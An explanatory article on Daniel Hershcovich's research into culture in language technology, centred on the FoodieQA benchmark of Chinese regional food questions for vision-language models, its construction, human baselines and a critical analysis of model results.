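# FoodieQA and Daniel Hershcovich's work on how vision-language models understand food culture

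## Hershcovich's research on culture, and why it uses food

Daniel Hershcovich is a tenure-track assistant professor of computer science at the University of Copenhagen. He works on natural language processing (NLP), the study of software that handles human language, and much of his research is about how well that software serves people from different cultures. He earned his doctorate at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem and worked on IBM's Project Debater between 2008 and 2019, according to his biography on the conference-talk site Underline. His homepage lists three research interests: adapting language models across cultures and languages, representing human values and knowledge in them explicitly, and studying language and identity through food. In 2024 he and eleven colleagues, with Wenyan Li as first author, published FoodieQA, a test of AI models' knowledge of China's regional food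 cultures.

FoodieQA mainly tests vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text as input and answer in text. In a common design, one neural network converts the image into lists of numbers, and a language model processes these together with the question. Here, "large language model" (LLM) means a model that works with text alone. Researchers often test VLMs with visual question answering (VQA), in which they show the model one or more images, ask a question about them and count the correct answers. For example, they might ask which of four regions a bowl of noodles comes from. Guessing would be right 25% of the time on average. To do better, a model has to recognise the dish and know something about it, and researchers can't tell from a wrong answer which of the two it failed to do.

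### Four ways in which cultures differ

Two years before FoodieQA, Hershcovich, Frank and colleagues (2022), in *Challenges and Strategies in Cross-Cultural NLP*, argued that researchers had worked hard to cover different languages but had neglected different cultures. Cultural and linguistic boundaries do not always match, since English speakers do not share one worldview, while the Nordic countries have a fairly homogeneous culture in several languages. In slides for a talk on the paper, Hershcovich (2022) wrote that "NLP is for people (not just languages)". The paper's framework has four dimensions.

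Linguistic form and style is how people phrase things. A Polish speaker can offer help in the imperative, which sounds rude in English. Recipes also differ in phrasing. In *Recipe Adaptation with Language Models*, a talk to food scientists at Copenhagen, Hershcovich (2023) compared an English recipe for Chinese okra salad with a Chinese one. The English recipe calls for 8 ounces (225 g) of okra. The Chinese recipe calls for about twenty pods, measures most of the seasonings in spoonfuls and lets the cook decide how much salt to add.

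Common ground is the knowledge that people in a culture assume everyone has. It includes the concepts they use to divide up the world (is a Danish *kop* a cup or a mug?) and the facts they reason from. For example, one English dataset of commonsense statements has an item on whether jalapeños or habaneros make the hotter sauce. The answer is common sense to people who cook with both peppers, but the item becomes a trivia question when translated for people who cook with neither.

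The authors use "aboutness" to mean what people care to talk about. Beer reviews are often used for sentiment analysis, the task of deciding whether a text is positive or negative, but they mean little where nobody drinks beer. The authors also contrast an earlier dataset entirely about pizza with a later one that tests whether models recognise *vada*, an Indian food.

Objectives and values are what people want and what they consider good. Where religion forbids alcohol, the same beer reviews may offend readers as well as bore them. In a milder example from his 2023 slides, Hershcovich asked a language model why people in each of several cultures would want to make kale chips, and listed variety, sustainability, enjoyment and health as possible reasons.

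The authors admit that these dimensions are hard to separate, but their framework distinguishes cultural knowledge from cultural values, which matters a great deal for FoodieQA. Cultural knowledge, roughly the common ground, is what members of a group know and take for granted, while cultural values are what they think is good or important. A person can know that a religion forbids alcohol and still enjoy a beer. Likewise, a model can contain accurate facts about a group without its outputs reflecting that group's judgements.

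Hershcovich works on both values and knowledge. A study listed on his ACL Anthology page examined how eleven LLMs judge limits on human rights. The models accepted limits on economic, social and cultural rights more often than limits on political and civil ones, and they endorsed such limits more often in Chinese and Hindi than in English or Romanian. People disagree about how a model should answer these questions. In 2022, Hershcovich and colleagues left a version of this problem unsolved, which is how language technology should respect what different cultures value when some of those values hurt people within them. FoodieQA mostly avoids the problem because it tests knowledge, such as whether a dish is sweet or sour, which doesn't depend on anyone's view of human rights.

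### Why food

Zhou, Karidi and colleagues, including Hershcovich, chose to study food in *Does Mapo Tofu Contain Coffee?* (2024) because it is "universally relevant yet culturally diverse". In his 2023 slides, Hershcovich also says that food carries meaning and is closely tied to identity. Outside his group, Riabi, Saha and Choudhury (2026) make a similar case in *The Anthropology of Food*, pointing out that food shapes identity, memory and social norms, and that anthropologists have long studied it for this reason.

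Food is also practical to study because cooks write down enormous numbers of recipes, and each recipe contains a lot of cultural information in a short text. Hershcovich says cuisines can differ in the ingredients people can get and like, units and writing style, kitchen equipment, techniques and their usual order, flavour, and texture. He also has a personal stake in the subject. He has been vegan for moral reasons since he was fifteen, and his research interests include promoting sustainable and diverse diets.

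One drawback of using food to test models is that a question that seems to have one correct answer may have several. Zhou and colleagues note, for example, that the cheese in the Italian dish *frico* can be either mozzarella or feta. A marking scheme that accepted only one of them would mark some correct answers wrong.

### Food studies without images

In 2023 Hershcovich described a four-part research agenda: understanding the role of culture in language technology, finding cultural bias in language models, building models that adapt to culture, and using models to bridge cultures. Most of the text-only food studies belong to the last part.

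The first of these was on adapting recipes between Chinese and English. A literal translation may call for ingredients that local shops don't sell, so the task is to rewrite the recipe for cooks in the other culture. In his 2023 talk, Hershcovich reported a preliminary collection of 2 million English recipes from various websites and 1.5 million Chinese ones from the site Xiachufang. The recipes weren't written as translations of one another, so the team paired them automatically, assuming that two recipes with equivalent titles describe the same dish. They then trained language models and translation systems on the pairs. This method produces a lot of data with little effort but relies heavily on titles, so the team also set out to collect adaptations written by people, and to have human judges rate the output for grammar, consistency, preservation of the original and cultural appropriateness.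 Yong Cao and colleagues published the work as *Cultural Adaptation of Recipes*. Later members of the group cite it as evidence that LLMs are good at the task.

Another approach is to search for a recipe that already exists in the target cuisine, so that the result is one a real cook wrote. Tianyi Hu, Maria Maistro and Hershcovich presented a framework and a benchmark for this in 2024. A follow-up, *Culinary Crossroads* (2025) by Hu, Morales-Garzón and colleagues, combines search with writing through retrieval augmentation, in which a search system gives the model real recipes before it composes its own. They found that models tend to rely on a small part of what the search returns and so waste much of the variety. Their remedy, CARRIAGE, adapts recipes to Spanish cuisine. An LLM first rewrites the title to fit Spanish naming conventions and eating habits, which gives the search better terms.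 The final prompt then asks for a Spanish version that differs from the ones the model has already produced.

Wine descriptions show more clearly how adaptation differs from translation. For *Do LLMs Understand Wine Descriptors Across Cultures?*, Zou, Wen and colleagues (2025) collected about 8,000 reviews by Chinese critics, some 3,200 of them in English, and over 16,000 by Western critics, and matched them by wine and vintage. They suggest replacing a Western critic's "raspberry", a fruit that few Chinese drinkers know, with the more familiar "blueberry". "Earthy" is praise in English, but the obvious Chinese translation suggests dirt.

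To measure how far the two groups differ, the researchers extracted the aromas from 250 reviews on each side and computed the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of aromas two reviews share divided by the number that appear in either. Pairs of Western reviews scored 0.14 on exact aromas, and pairs with one Western and one Chinese review scored 0.08. When aromas were grouped into broad families such as "fruit", the scores were 0.48 and 0.40. The gap is modest, and even two Western critics seldom name the same aromas. Most of the Chinese reviews come from three critics, so some of what looks like a Chinese style may be specific to them.

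LLMs then adapted the reviews, and five bilingual judges, one of them a Master of Wine, rated the results from 1 to 7. From English into Chinese, ChatGPT (GPT-4o) scored highest for overall quality, with 5.9 against 5.0 for the human translations. But on cultural proximity, meaning how familiar the wording feels to the target reader, it scored 4.5 and the human translations 5.8. No other system in the comparison scored lower on proximity. A self-explanation prompt raised ChatGPT's proximity score to 5.75, but faithfulness to the facts of the review fell to 4.94, from 6.38 for a direct translation. Some of that loss is inherent in cultural adaptation, since replacing raspberry with blueberry, for example, slightly changes the description of the wine.

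The study by Zhou and colleagues is the closest to FoodieQA in purpose, because it tests what models know without asking them to rewrite anything. Its dataset, FmLAMA, contains 33,600 dish entries from Wikidata, the free database behind Wikipedia, and covers 128 countries of origin. The researchers wrote sentences such as "X is a dish made with Y" in English, Chinese, Arabic, Korean, Russian and Hebrew, filled in a dish's name, and had each model assign a probability to every candidate ingredient.

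They scored the resulting ranking by average precision:

AP = (1/n) × Σₖ (P@k × rel@k)

Here n is the number of ingredients that Wikidata lists for the dish, P@k is the share of the top k candidates that are correct, and rel@k is 1 if the candidate at rank k is correct and 0 otherwise. If a dish has two listed ingredients and the model ranks them first and fourth, the score is (1/1 + 2/4) / 2, or 0.75. The average of these scores over all dishes is the mean average precision (mAP). The authors also paid people familiar with each cuisine to judge the top answers from Llama 3, the strongest of the eight models, and these judges could accept sensible substitutes. The table gives some results for English prompts.

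| Country of origin | Dishes | Eight models, mAP (%) | Llama 3, mAP (%) | Llama 3, human judges (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 285 | 21.99 | 36.58 | 70.26 |
| India | 132 | 22.15 | 37.62 | 63.72 |
| Iran | 21 | 20.93 | 45.72 | 51.70 |
| United Kingdom | 83 | 17.43 | 32.15 | 72.33 |
| China | 97 | 18.23 | 30.39 | 68.96 |
| Italy | 215 | 14.00 | 29.62 | 55.70 |
| Russia | 27 | 7.37 | 11.77 | 44.86 |

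The paper concludes that LLMs have a pronounced bias towards food knowledge from the United States, but its results are mixed. American dishes do well on every measure and come first on an automatic score that gives credit for near misses. However, Indian dishes score slightly higher on mAP, and Iranian dishes lead by a wide margin on Llama 3, though there are only 21 of them and they lose that lead when human judges rate the answers. The judges also differed from country to country, which weakens comparisons of the human ratings. The eight-model average includes five models, all of older designs, that did worse overall than a crude rule that always names the ten most common ingredients. The results still show that the models knew American food well and Russian food badly.

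The mistakes are perhaps more informative than the scores. Pasta made up 47% of Llama 3's wrong answers for Italian dishes, and butter made up 45% for French dishes. The model partly identified the country but answered with a stereotype. Naming the country in the prompt raised scores. With Llama 3, English prompts produced higher scores than prompts in the other five languages for every cuisine, including Chinese and Russian.

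All these studies divide cultures coarsely. FmLAMA assigns each dish to its country of origin and excludes any dish with more than one. The recipe and wine studies compare Chinese with English or "Western". A model could do well on all of them without distinguishing how people eat in Sichuan from how they eat in Guangdong. The 2022 framework included a warning against treating all speakers of a language as homogeneous, and Hershcovich listed the region as a level of culture between the social group and the country.

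None of them use pictures either, which is a large omission because people often recognise food by sight before they can name it. Zhou and colleagues collected images for FmLAMA but left them for later research. The average Wikidata entry lists about two ingredients, which gives little idea of the dish as served. FoodieQA addresses both gaps with photographs of dishes and questions about China's regions.

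### Where the work is heading

His newer projects go in two directions, and one of them isn't about food. CuRe, short for Cultural Reasoning for Responsible Language Model Development, runs from 2026 to 2030 and is funded by the Independent Research Fund Denmark. It uses Danish literature to test how language models interpret culture, and its summary explicitly describes a shift away from "facts or stereotypes". The project relies on literary experts to design the evaluation because no reference can settle a question about a novel the way a list of ingredients can settle one about a dish.

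Hershcovich is also extending his work from what models know about food to what people do with it. In November 2025 Hershcovich (2025) advertised a two-year postdoctoral post, to start in March 2026, on AI agents that help consumers waste less food. Agents are systems that carry out tasks over many steps, and the post concerns how to align them, or make them pursue what people want. The stated goal is "measurable outcomes for consumers", which is a harder standard to meet than a good score on a question-answering test.

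## How FoodieQA was built and what its questions measure

Hotpot is one of the most popular dishes in China, but it varies by region. In Beijing, it is mutton served in a traditional copper pot. Guangdong has a famous version with a porridge base, while Chaoshan, on the same province's coast, specialises in beef. In Sichuan and Chongqing, chillies and Sichuan peppercorns make the broth spicy and numbing. *FoodieQA* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) opens with this example because most earlier datasets, including FmLAMA, treat a country as a single food culture.

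### Photographs and dish descriptions

To choose which cuisines to cover, the team started with China's traditional "eight major cuisines", which are Sichuan, Guangdong (Cantonese), Shandong, Jiangsu, Zhejiang, Fujian, Hunan and Anhui. They added the Northwest, the Northeast, Xinjiang, Jiangxi and Inner Mongolia to cover more regions. That makes 13, but the authors count 14, and their map shows the missing one, Guizhou.

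Next, the team needed photographs. VLMs are trained on huge numbers of images from the web, so a test built from web photographs may include some of a model's training data. This is called data contamination, and it inflates the model's score. To avoid it, the team circulated a survey on the Chinese social media platforms WeChat and Douban, asking people for pictures from their own phones and cameras. Participants had to choose the cuisine, give the dish's specific name ("mapo tofu", not just "tofu"), say whether it came from a home kitchen, a restaurant, a canteen or a delivery service, and confirm that the picture had never been online. The survey collected 502 photographs in about a month and a half. The team discarded 113 for poor quality, mostly because they were blurry, off-centre or didn't match the dish, and kept 389.

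Publishing the photographs could undo this work, so the team restricts access to them. The team, which publishes as lyan62, hosts *FoodieQA* on the dataset-sharing platform Hugging Face under terms that let researchers use the data to test models but not to train them. Researchers also have to request access, which the team describes in its *FoodieQA* code repository as a protection against web crawlers.

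The photographs cover the regions unevenly. Sichuan and Guangdong account for a third of the pictures. The Northeast has 1.1%, or about four pictures, and Inner Mongolia, Jiangxi and Anhui together have about six. Shandong, one of the eight major cuisines, has no category of its own in the paper's chart of the photographs. The team looked for pictures of 14 cuisines, but those people sent in cover that range less well. Four pictures are too few to show much about a model's knowledge of northeastern food.

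The third step was to describe well-known local dishes in a standard form with 17 fields, including main ingredient, flavour, colour, cooking techniques, region, cuisine type, dishware and eating habits. For example, the entry for pork with *meigancai* (preserved mustard greens) describes a salty, savoury Hakka dish of pork belly, the colour of soy sauce, served warm in a bowl with the meat on top of the greens. Eight native Chinese speakers wrote the entries, spending about 11 minutes on each dish. They described food from their home regions where they could. For other regions, they took information from the web and asked friends from the area to check it. The paper's acknowledgements name 16 of these local experts. The entries supply the answers to 961 of FoodieQA's 1,364 questions.

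### The three tasks

In the multi-image task, the model sees four photographs and chooses the one that answers a question, such as "Which is a cold dish in Sichuan cuisine?" FoodieQA compares this to reading a restaurant menu with pictures. The team sorted the photographs into 28 groups by cuisine and type of food. Five annotators from five regions then wrote the questions by hand, looking at four photographs from the same group at a time without the dishes' names. Each question had to require looking at the photographs, go beyond naming the dish, and have only one correct answer. After checking, 403 questions remained.

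Each question in the single-image task shows one dish without naming it. One asks whether the dish is a speciality of Jiangsu, Beijing and Tianjin, Hong Kong, or Guangxi. The team generated the 256 questions from templates, taking the right answer from the dish's entry and the wrong ones from other values of the same field. The questions cover 103 of the photographs.

The text task names the dish instead of showing a photograph. One example is "What is the flavour of 白切鸡 [white-cut chicken]?", with the options "spicy", "crispy outside but tender inside", "soft" and "salty". The 705 questions also come from templates, with three or four wordings per question type.

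Templates make it quick to write many questions, but the questions can contain clues to their answers. Two of the four options for white-cut chicken describe texture, so somebody who had never heard of the dish could rule them out and guess between the other two. Another text question asks which cuisine has Yangcheng Lake crab as a speciality, and knowing that the lake is in Jiangsu is enough to answer it. Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber (2025), in *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?*, call such clues shortcuts and warn that they lead researchers to overestimate what a model knows. They suggest removing part of the question, for instance by showing only the options, and checking whether the model still beats random guessing.

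### Why the text questions are only in Chinese

The team translated the visual questions into English with DeepL, and two bilingual PhD students checked the translations. The team left the text questions in Chinese because dish names don't translate well.

Their example is 夫妻肺片 (*fūqī fèipiàn*), a cold Sichuan dish of thinly sliced beef and offal in a spicy, numbing sauce. The name literally means "couple's lung slices". The couple in the name sold the dish in Chengdu in the 1930s, and cooks rarely put lung in it, so a literal translation misleads English readers about the ingredients. A translation by meaning, such as the paper's "Sliced Beef and Ox Tongue in Chilli Sauce", would give away the answer to any question about the dish's flavour or main ingredient.

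Official translators haven't settled on a name either. Before the 2008 Olympics, Beijing wanted restaurants to replace "husband and wife's lung slice" with "beef and ox tripe in chili sauce", according to the Los Angeles Times' *China makes “kung pao chicken” official for Olympics*. A menu list on a Beijing government website uses "Couple's Sliced Beef in Chili Sauce". The translations differ on the tongue and tripe, but they all mention the chilli.

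Leaving the question in Chinese avoids this, but it means the text task can't show whether a model that answers correctly in Chinese would also know the dish in English. The visual tasks do allow a comparison between the two languages.

### Checking the questions and scoring people

Each question then went to two annotators who had not written it. They answered it without a search engine and could flag it as flawed. The team dropped 87 multi-image, 88 single-image and 135 text questions this way.

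These annotators were the same eight people who had described the dishes, five PhD students and three postdoctoral researchers who all co-authored the paper. They estimated that someone who took part in every stage spent about 37 hours on the work. Their answers also provided the human baseline score against which the paper compares the models.

| Task | Questions | Human accuracy (%) | Agreement (κ) |
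|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-image | 403 | 91.7 | 0.834 |
| Single-image, all | 256 | 74.4 | 0.556 |
| Single-image, in-domain | 168 | 81.8 | 0.674 |
| Text, all | 705 | 56.2 | 0.470 |
| Text, in-domain | 307 | 85.7 | 0.808 |

The last column is Cohen's kappa, which measures how often two people agree after allowing for luck:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of questions on which the two annotators gave the same answer, and pₑ is the share expected by chance. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. FoodieQA also reports excluding multi-image questions without "full agreement". Presumably this means the annotators had to agree that the question was sound, since κ would be 1 if they had to agree on the answer.

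The overall accuracy scores include random guesses, because annotators who thought a question was beyond their knowledge wrote "I don't know" and then guessed. Questions they didn't mark this way count as in-domain. On the text task, only 307 of the 705 questions were in-domain, so the 56.2% score includes guesses on more than half of the questions.

The table allows an estimate of how they did on the rest. An accuracy of 56.2% on 705 questions is about 396 right answers, and 85.7% on 307 is about 263. That leaves about 133 right answers on the other 398 questions, or 33%, against 25% for guessing. The same calculation for the single-image task gives about 60% on the remaining 88 questions, which is far better than chance. Perhaps one of the two annotators often did know the dish, or perhaps a photograph helps people choose sensibly even when they can't name the dish.

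FoodieQA calls its overall human scores a lower bound. The LLMs it reports as surpassing human accuracy on the text task beat a score of 56.2%, which all this guessing had lowered. Beating each region's own cooks on their own food would be much more impressive, but FoodieQA has no such baseline. Its eight annotators came from Sichuan, Chongqing, Shaanxi, Guangdong, Jiangsu, Jiangxi and Shandong. None was from Xinjiang, for example, so every question about Xinjiang's food went to outsiders. But the annotators had helped to build the test and were used to its format, which probably raised their scores a little.

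### Which task tests regional knowledge

FoodieQA's stated subject is regional food culture, but its three tasks test knowledge of it to very different degrees. The table shows how many questions of each type they contain, with some of the paper's smaller categories merged.

| What the question asks about | Multi-image | Single-image | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region or cuisine type | 15 | 135 | 295 |
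| Ingredients | 119 | 10 | 70 |
| Taste or flavour | 50 | 46 | 117 |
| Cooking techniques | 45 | 51 | 127 |
| Presentation | 23 | 14 | 25 |
| Type of food | 60 | – | – |
| Colour | 36 | – | – |
| Eating habits | 27 | – | – |
| Hot or cold dish | – | – | 71 |
| Other | 28 | – | – |
| Total | 403 | 256 | 705 |

Ingredients, type of food and colour make up 215 of the 403 multi-image questions, and region only 15, probably because of how the team grouped the photographs. If four dishes all come from Fujian, there is little point in asking which one does. In the single-image task, by contrast, more than half of the questions are about region or cuisine type.

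The multi-image task therefore mostly tests close inspection of the images and general knowledge of food. Most people could answer "If you want soup, which dish would you choose?" about a cuisine they had never tasted. The single-image task tests regional knowledge better, because the model usually has to identify the dish and then recall something about it. The annotators judged that 73.4% of the single-image questions needed more than one step of reasoning, compared with 25.3% of the multi-image questions and 1.6% of the text questions. The text task also tests regional knowledge, but it doesn't require the model to recognise anything.

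A small experiment in the paper supports this reading. A person with no special knowledge of Chinese food answered 100 randomly chosen questions in English, scoring 77.2% on the multi-image task and 46.5% on the single-image task, 14 and 28 percentage points below the Chinese annotators. Knowing the food culture seems to raise scores about twice as much when there is only one picture. The exact ratio means little with one person and a small sample, but the difference is in the direction expected from the question types.

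The division isn't perfectly clean. The question about a cold Sichuan dish mentions a region even though it is mainly about how the food is served. Identifying ingredients can also take experience. One question about four dishes from the Fujian group asks which would suit somebody who likes intestine, and a person who has never eaten it may not recognise it on a plate.

*CulturalMenuBench* (Zeng, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a later food benchmark, classifies all of FoodieQA as "one-hop", meaning that each question takes a single step to answer. This is hard to reconcile with the annotators' 73.4%, unless recognising the dish doesn't count as a step. The paper's other criticism is fairer. FoodieQA has no pictures of the cooking process, so a model has to infer how a dish was cooked from how it looks when finished.

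### Thin and thick description

Anthropologists might object that short factual questions are a poor way to study a food culture. They distinguish between thin and thick description, a contrast associated with Clifford Geertz. *Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs* (Adilazuarda, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2024) defines a thin description as an outside record of what a group does or believes, and a thick one as including the members' own account of why. Riabi and colleagues consider most NLP research on food thin, including the ingredient study by Zhou and colleagues. They don't discuss FoodieQA, but the criticism fits it, because template questions can test whether a model knows which cuisine *fūqī fèipiàn* belongs to, but not what the dish means to somebody who grew up eating it in Chengdu.

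Riabi and colleagues also show that where a dish comes from is a poor guide to who eats it. In 2024, naan and butter chicken were among the most ordered dishes on the delivery service DoorDash in Canada. A question about the origin of naan would not capture this, and FoodieQA's questions about region have the same limitation within China. In *Culture is Not Trivia*, Naitian Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman (2025) raise a more radical objection, that culture is something people do and that a system that learns facts from what people say about their customs ends up with stereotypes. FoodieQA's answer key is open to this objection because it describes "representative" dishes, which may be what a region is famous for more than what its people usually eat. The objection applies less to the photographs, which show meals that people actually had.

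Multiple choice is a limited test, but its scores are easy to compare. Eight people and fifteen models can take the same test, guessing gives a known score of 25%, and nobody has to judge the answers. Balepur and colleagues criticize multiple choice in general but consider it well suited to checking objective facts. It can also handle dishes that have several correct recipes. If a cook can make *frico* with either mozzarella or feta, the question still has one correct answer as long as only one of the two is among the options.

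It works less well for taste. One text question asks for the flavour of Yangcheng Lake crab and offers sweet, fresh and tasty, soft and fragrant, or a meaty aroma. A crab lover could defend at least two of these. Commonsense questions carry the same risk. Balepur and colleagues cite a study in which users rated an officially wrong option as the most plausible more than 20% of the time. The annotators could flag questions like the crab one, and presumably they removed the worst, but 163 of the 961 questions that the team made from templates are still about flavour.

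## What models got right and wrong on FoodieQA

In 2024, Li and colleagues tested eight VLMs and seven LLMs with no prior training on the questions. They tried four prompts for each task and reported each model's best score. The table shows the results for the two visual tasks. GPT-4V and GPT-4o are closed models from OpenAI, and the other six VLMs are open-weight.

| Accuracy in 2024 (%) | Multi-image, Chinese | Multi-image, English | Single-image, Chinese | Single-image, English |
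|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 91.7 | 77.2 (one outsider) | 74.4 | 46.5 (one outsider) |
| GPT-4o | 86.4 | 80.6 | 72.7 | 68.0 |
| GPT-4V | 78.9 | 69.2 | 63.7 | 60.2 |
| Idefics2-8B | 50.9 | 41.7 | 46.9 | 52.7 |
| Mantis-8B | 46.7 | 43.7 | 41.8 | 47.7 |
| Qwen-VL-12B | 32.3 | 27.5 | 48.8 | 43.0 |
| Phi-3-vision-4.2B | 29.0 | 33.8 | 42.6 | 44.5 |
| Yi-VL-34B | – | – | 52.7 | 48.1 |
| Yi-VL-6B | – | – | 49.6 | 41.4 |

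According to the paper's abstract, open-weight VLMs fall short of people by "41%" on the multi-image task and "21%" on the single-image task. These are the percentage-point gaps between people and the best open-weight model on each task in Chinese, Idefics2 (40.8 points behind) and Yi-VL-34B (21.7). Closed models are within 10% of human levels, also according to the abstract. That is true of GPT-4o, which was 5.3 points behind on the multi-image task and 1.8 on the single-image task, but GPT-4V was 12.8 and 10.7 points behind.

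FoodieQA is a small test, so some of these gaps could be luck. The usual 95% margin of error for a score is

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of questions. For Idefics2 on the 403 multi-image questions this gives about 5 points either way, and for Yi-VL-34B on the 256 single-image questions about 6. The margin for a gap is wider, because both scores are uncertain.

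| Gap to people, in Chinese (percentage points) | Multi-image | Single-image |
|---|---|---|
| Best open-weight model | 40.8 ± 5.6 | 21.7 ± 8.1 |
| GPT-4V | 12.8 ± 4.8 | 10.7 ± 8.0 |
| GPT-4o | 5.3 ± 4.3 | 1.8 ± 7.6 |

The open-weight models and GPT-4V clearly did worse than people. GPT-4o probably did a little worse than people on the multi-image task and about as well on the single-image task. These margins are rough because the single-image questions share 103 photographs, which makes them less independent than the formula assumes, and because picking the best of four prompts raises the models' scores by a point or two. The ranking of the open-weight models on the single-image task is mostly noise.

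The largest gap, 41 points on the multi-image task, probably arose because the models were bad at comparing four images at once, and had little to do with Chinese food. The outsider with no special knowledge of Chinese food scored 77.2% on that task in English, while the four open-weight models scored between 27.5% and 43.7%. With only one picture, all four models did better and the outsider did much worse. If the models had mainly lacked cultural knowledge, they should have struggled where the outsider did. Phi-3-vision's 29.0% in Chinese is hard to tell apart from guessing.

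The single-image scores are better evidence of cultural knowledge. GPT-4o scored 21 points higher than the outsider on those questions, so it could answer many questions about Chinese food that a foreigner without a special interest in it couldn't.

### Did language models beat people on text?

The abstract also says that LLMs surpassed human accuracy on the text task, but only two of the seven did. Li and colleagues' code repository lists exact scores of 68.2% for Alibaba's Qwen2-7B and 61.0% for GPT-4, against 56.2% for people. The other five are Llama3-8B-Chinese (47.4%), Yi-34B (46.4%), Phi-3-medium (41.3%), Mistral-7B (35.2%) and Yi-6B (25.5%). GPT-4's lead of 4.8 points is slightly smaller than its margin of error, so only Qwen2 clearly beat people.

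The human score of 56.2% is easy to beat because each annotator knew the food of some regions and guessed about others. People scored 85.7% on the 307 in-domain questions, which covered food they knew, but the paper gives no separate model scores for these. If Qwen2 did equally well on familiar and unfamiliar dishes, it was about 17 points behind people on the in-domain questions. It could also have matched them there by getting 263 of the 307 right and 55% of the remaining questions. The published figures fit both possibilities, but they do show that Qwen2 had broader knowledge of the country's dishes than the annotators.

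Li and colleagues suggest that Qwen2 did well because its training data covered the subject. The annotators took some of their dish descriptions from public pages, possibly including Baidu Baike, a Chinese online encyclopedia, and Qwen2, which was made by a Chinese company, may well have trained on the same pages. Reading an encyclopedia is a good way to learn that a dish comes from Jiangsu. The overlap would be a problem if the correct option repeated the encyclopedia's wording, because a model could then pick the familiar phrase without knowing much about the dish.

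### Do web photographs make the test easier?

To see whether using private photographs mattered, the team searched the web for pictures of the same dishes. They found them for 171 of the 256 single-image questions and tested three models on both sets of pictures. The scores are averages over the four prompts.

| Model | Private photographs (%) | Web photographs (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
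| Qwen-VL-12B | 43.8 | 48.0 | 4.2 |
| Yi-VL-6B | 47.6 | 50.9 | 3.3 |
| Idefics2-8B | 45.6 | 47.1 | 1.5 |

Li and colleagues read this as a sign of possible data contamination and conclude that private photographs are crucial for a fair test. The evidence for that is weak, because the gains amount to only three to seven extra correct answers on 171 questions. All three models improved, which is mildly reassuring, but they answered the same questions about the same replacement pictures, so their results aren't independent.

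Even if the gains are real, contamination is only one explanation. Web searches for a dish tend to return typical examples, often well lit and neatly plated, while a phone picture of somebody's dinner may show an odd version in bad light. A model that had seen neither picture would still do better on the web picture. To separate the two explanations, researchers could cook the dishes, photograph them the way a recipe site would, and keep the pictures offline. If models did as well on those as on the web pictures, contamination would not be needed to explain the gain.

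I still expect private photographs to be the safer choice, because a model can't have memorised a picture it never had access to.

### What the picture adds to the name

Another experiment tested whether models use the photograph. It used only Idefics2, since some of the other models, including the Yi-VL ones, don't accept questions without an image. Idefics2 averaged 32.5% over the four prompts when given the dish's name without the picture, and 41.1% when given both. For example, it placed *niangpi* (酿皮), a cold noodle dish, in the Northwest only when given the picture.

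The gain ranged from 4 to 14 points depending on the wording of the prompt. Some of it may also come from the format, because a model built to answer questions about images may work worse without one. But the picture clearly helped Idefics2, which did best of all (45.3%) with the picture alone.

### What the name adds to the picture

The most informative probe did the reverse, adding the dish's name to the single-image questions.

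| Average over four prompts (%) | Picture only | Picture and name | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-VL-34B | 50.7 | 77.1 | +26.4 |
| Yi-VL-6B | 47.9 | 71.8 | +23.9 |
| Idefics2-8B | 45.3 | 41.1 | −4.2 |

Providing the dish's name helped the Yi models a lot. It eliminated more than half of Yi-VL-34B's errors and raised its score above the 72.7% that GPT-4o achieved without names.

Answering a single-image question takes two steps, identifying the dish and then recalling where it comes from or how it tastes. Giving the model the dish's name leaves only the second step, so the name helps only if the model has information about the dish. Because names helped Yi-VL-34B so much, it must often have had the relevant information but failed to connect it to the photograph. Li and colleagues therefore call recognition a possible bottleneck for the Yi models.

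There are other explanations, and I think they account for some of the effect:

- **The name can contain the answer.** Chinese dish names often state an ingredient, a technique or a place. One dish in the test is *Tong'an fengrou* (同安封肉), a pork dish, and anybody who knows that Tong'an is in Fujian can say where it comes from without having heard of it.
- **The photograph may not be enough.** Several regions braise pork in soy sauce, and the results can look much the same. A name settles which dish it is, but the model didn't necessarily fail to see anything.

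Yi-34B and Yi-6B, text-only models from the same family as Yi-VL, scored only 46.4% and 25.5% on the text task, although those questions also give the dish's name. If the Yi models knew so much about named dishes, they should have done better. But the text questions do seem to cover more obscure dishes, since people also found them harder, and Yi-6B's score is so close to chance that it may have had trouble with the answer format. Models may also do much better with both the name and the picture than with either alone, but nobody can check this without testing Yi-VL on the name alone.

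Idefics2's result doesn't show that it recognised the dishes. The names were in Chinese, and the paper treats Idefics2 as a mainly English model. It scored only 32.5% from names alone, so it probably couldn't make much use of them. A more direct test for all these models would be to show them the photograph and ask for the dish's name.

### Language, taste and region

The paper concludes that models trained on both Chinese and English do better with Chinese questions, and that the others do better with English ones. All six open-weight models fit this pattern on the single-image task. Qwen-VL and the two Yi models scored 5 to 8 points higher in Chinese, while Idefics2, Mantis and Phi-3-vision scored 2 to 6 points higher in English.

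On the multi-image task, every model except Phi-3-vision did better in Chinese. Idefics2 scored 9 points lower when the questions were in English, although it scored 6 points higher in English on the single-image task. Perhaps the machine translation damaged some of the multi-image questions. GPT-4V and GPT-4o did better in Chinese on both tasks, by between 3 and 10 points, so testing only in English would underestimate them.

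Li and colleagues found that the models did well on questions about cooking techniques and ingredients but, on the multi-image task, poorly on taste and region. The weakness on taste is plausible because a photo can show sliced meat or a wok-fried surface but not sourness, so the model has to identify the dish or infer its taste from clues such as chillies. The Yi models were relatively good at flavour, which fits the idea that they had more knowledge of food than their image recognition allowed them to use.

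These comparisons are based on few questions, though. Only 15 multi-image questions are about region, so each is worth nearly 7 points, and a score of 50% has a margin of error of about 25 points either way. For the 50 questions on taste, the margin is about 14 points. On the single-image task, the good results for ingredients come from 10 questions.

The same caution applies to comparing the models' performance across cuisines. The best model on the multi-image task did well on barbecue and Xinjiang dishes but badly on Shanghai ones. No model stood out on Sichuan food, which surprised the authors because Sichuan cuisine is popular and presumably common online. But the multi-image task compares dishes from the same group, so knowing what Sichuan food generally looks like doesn't help in choosing between four Sichuan dishes.

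### Newer models

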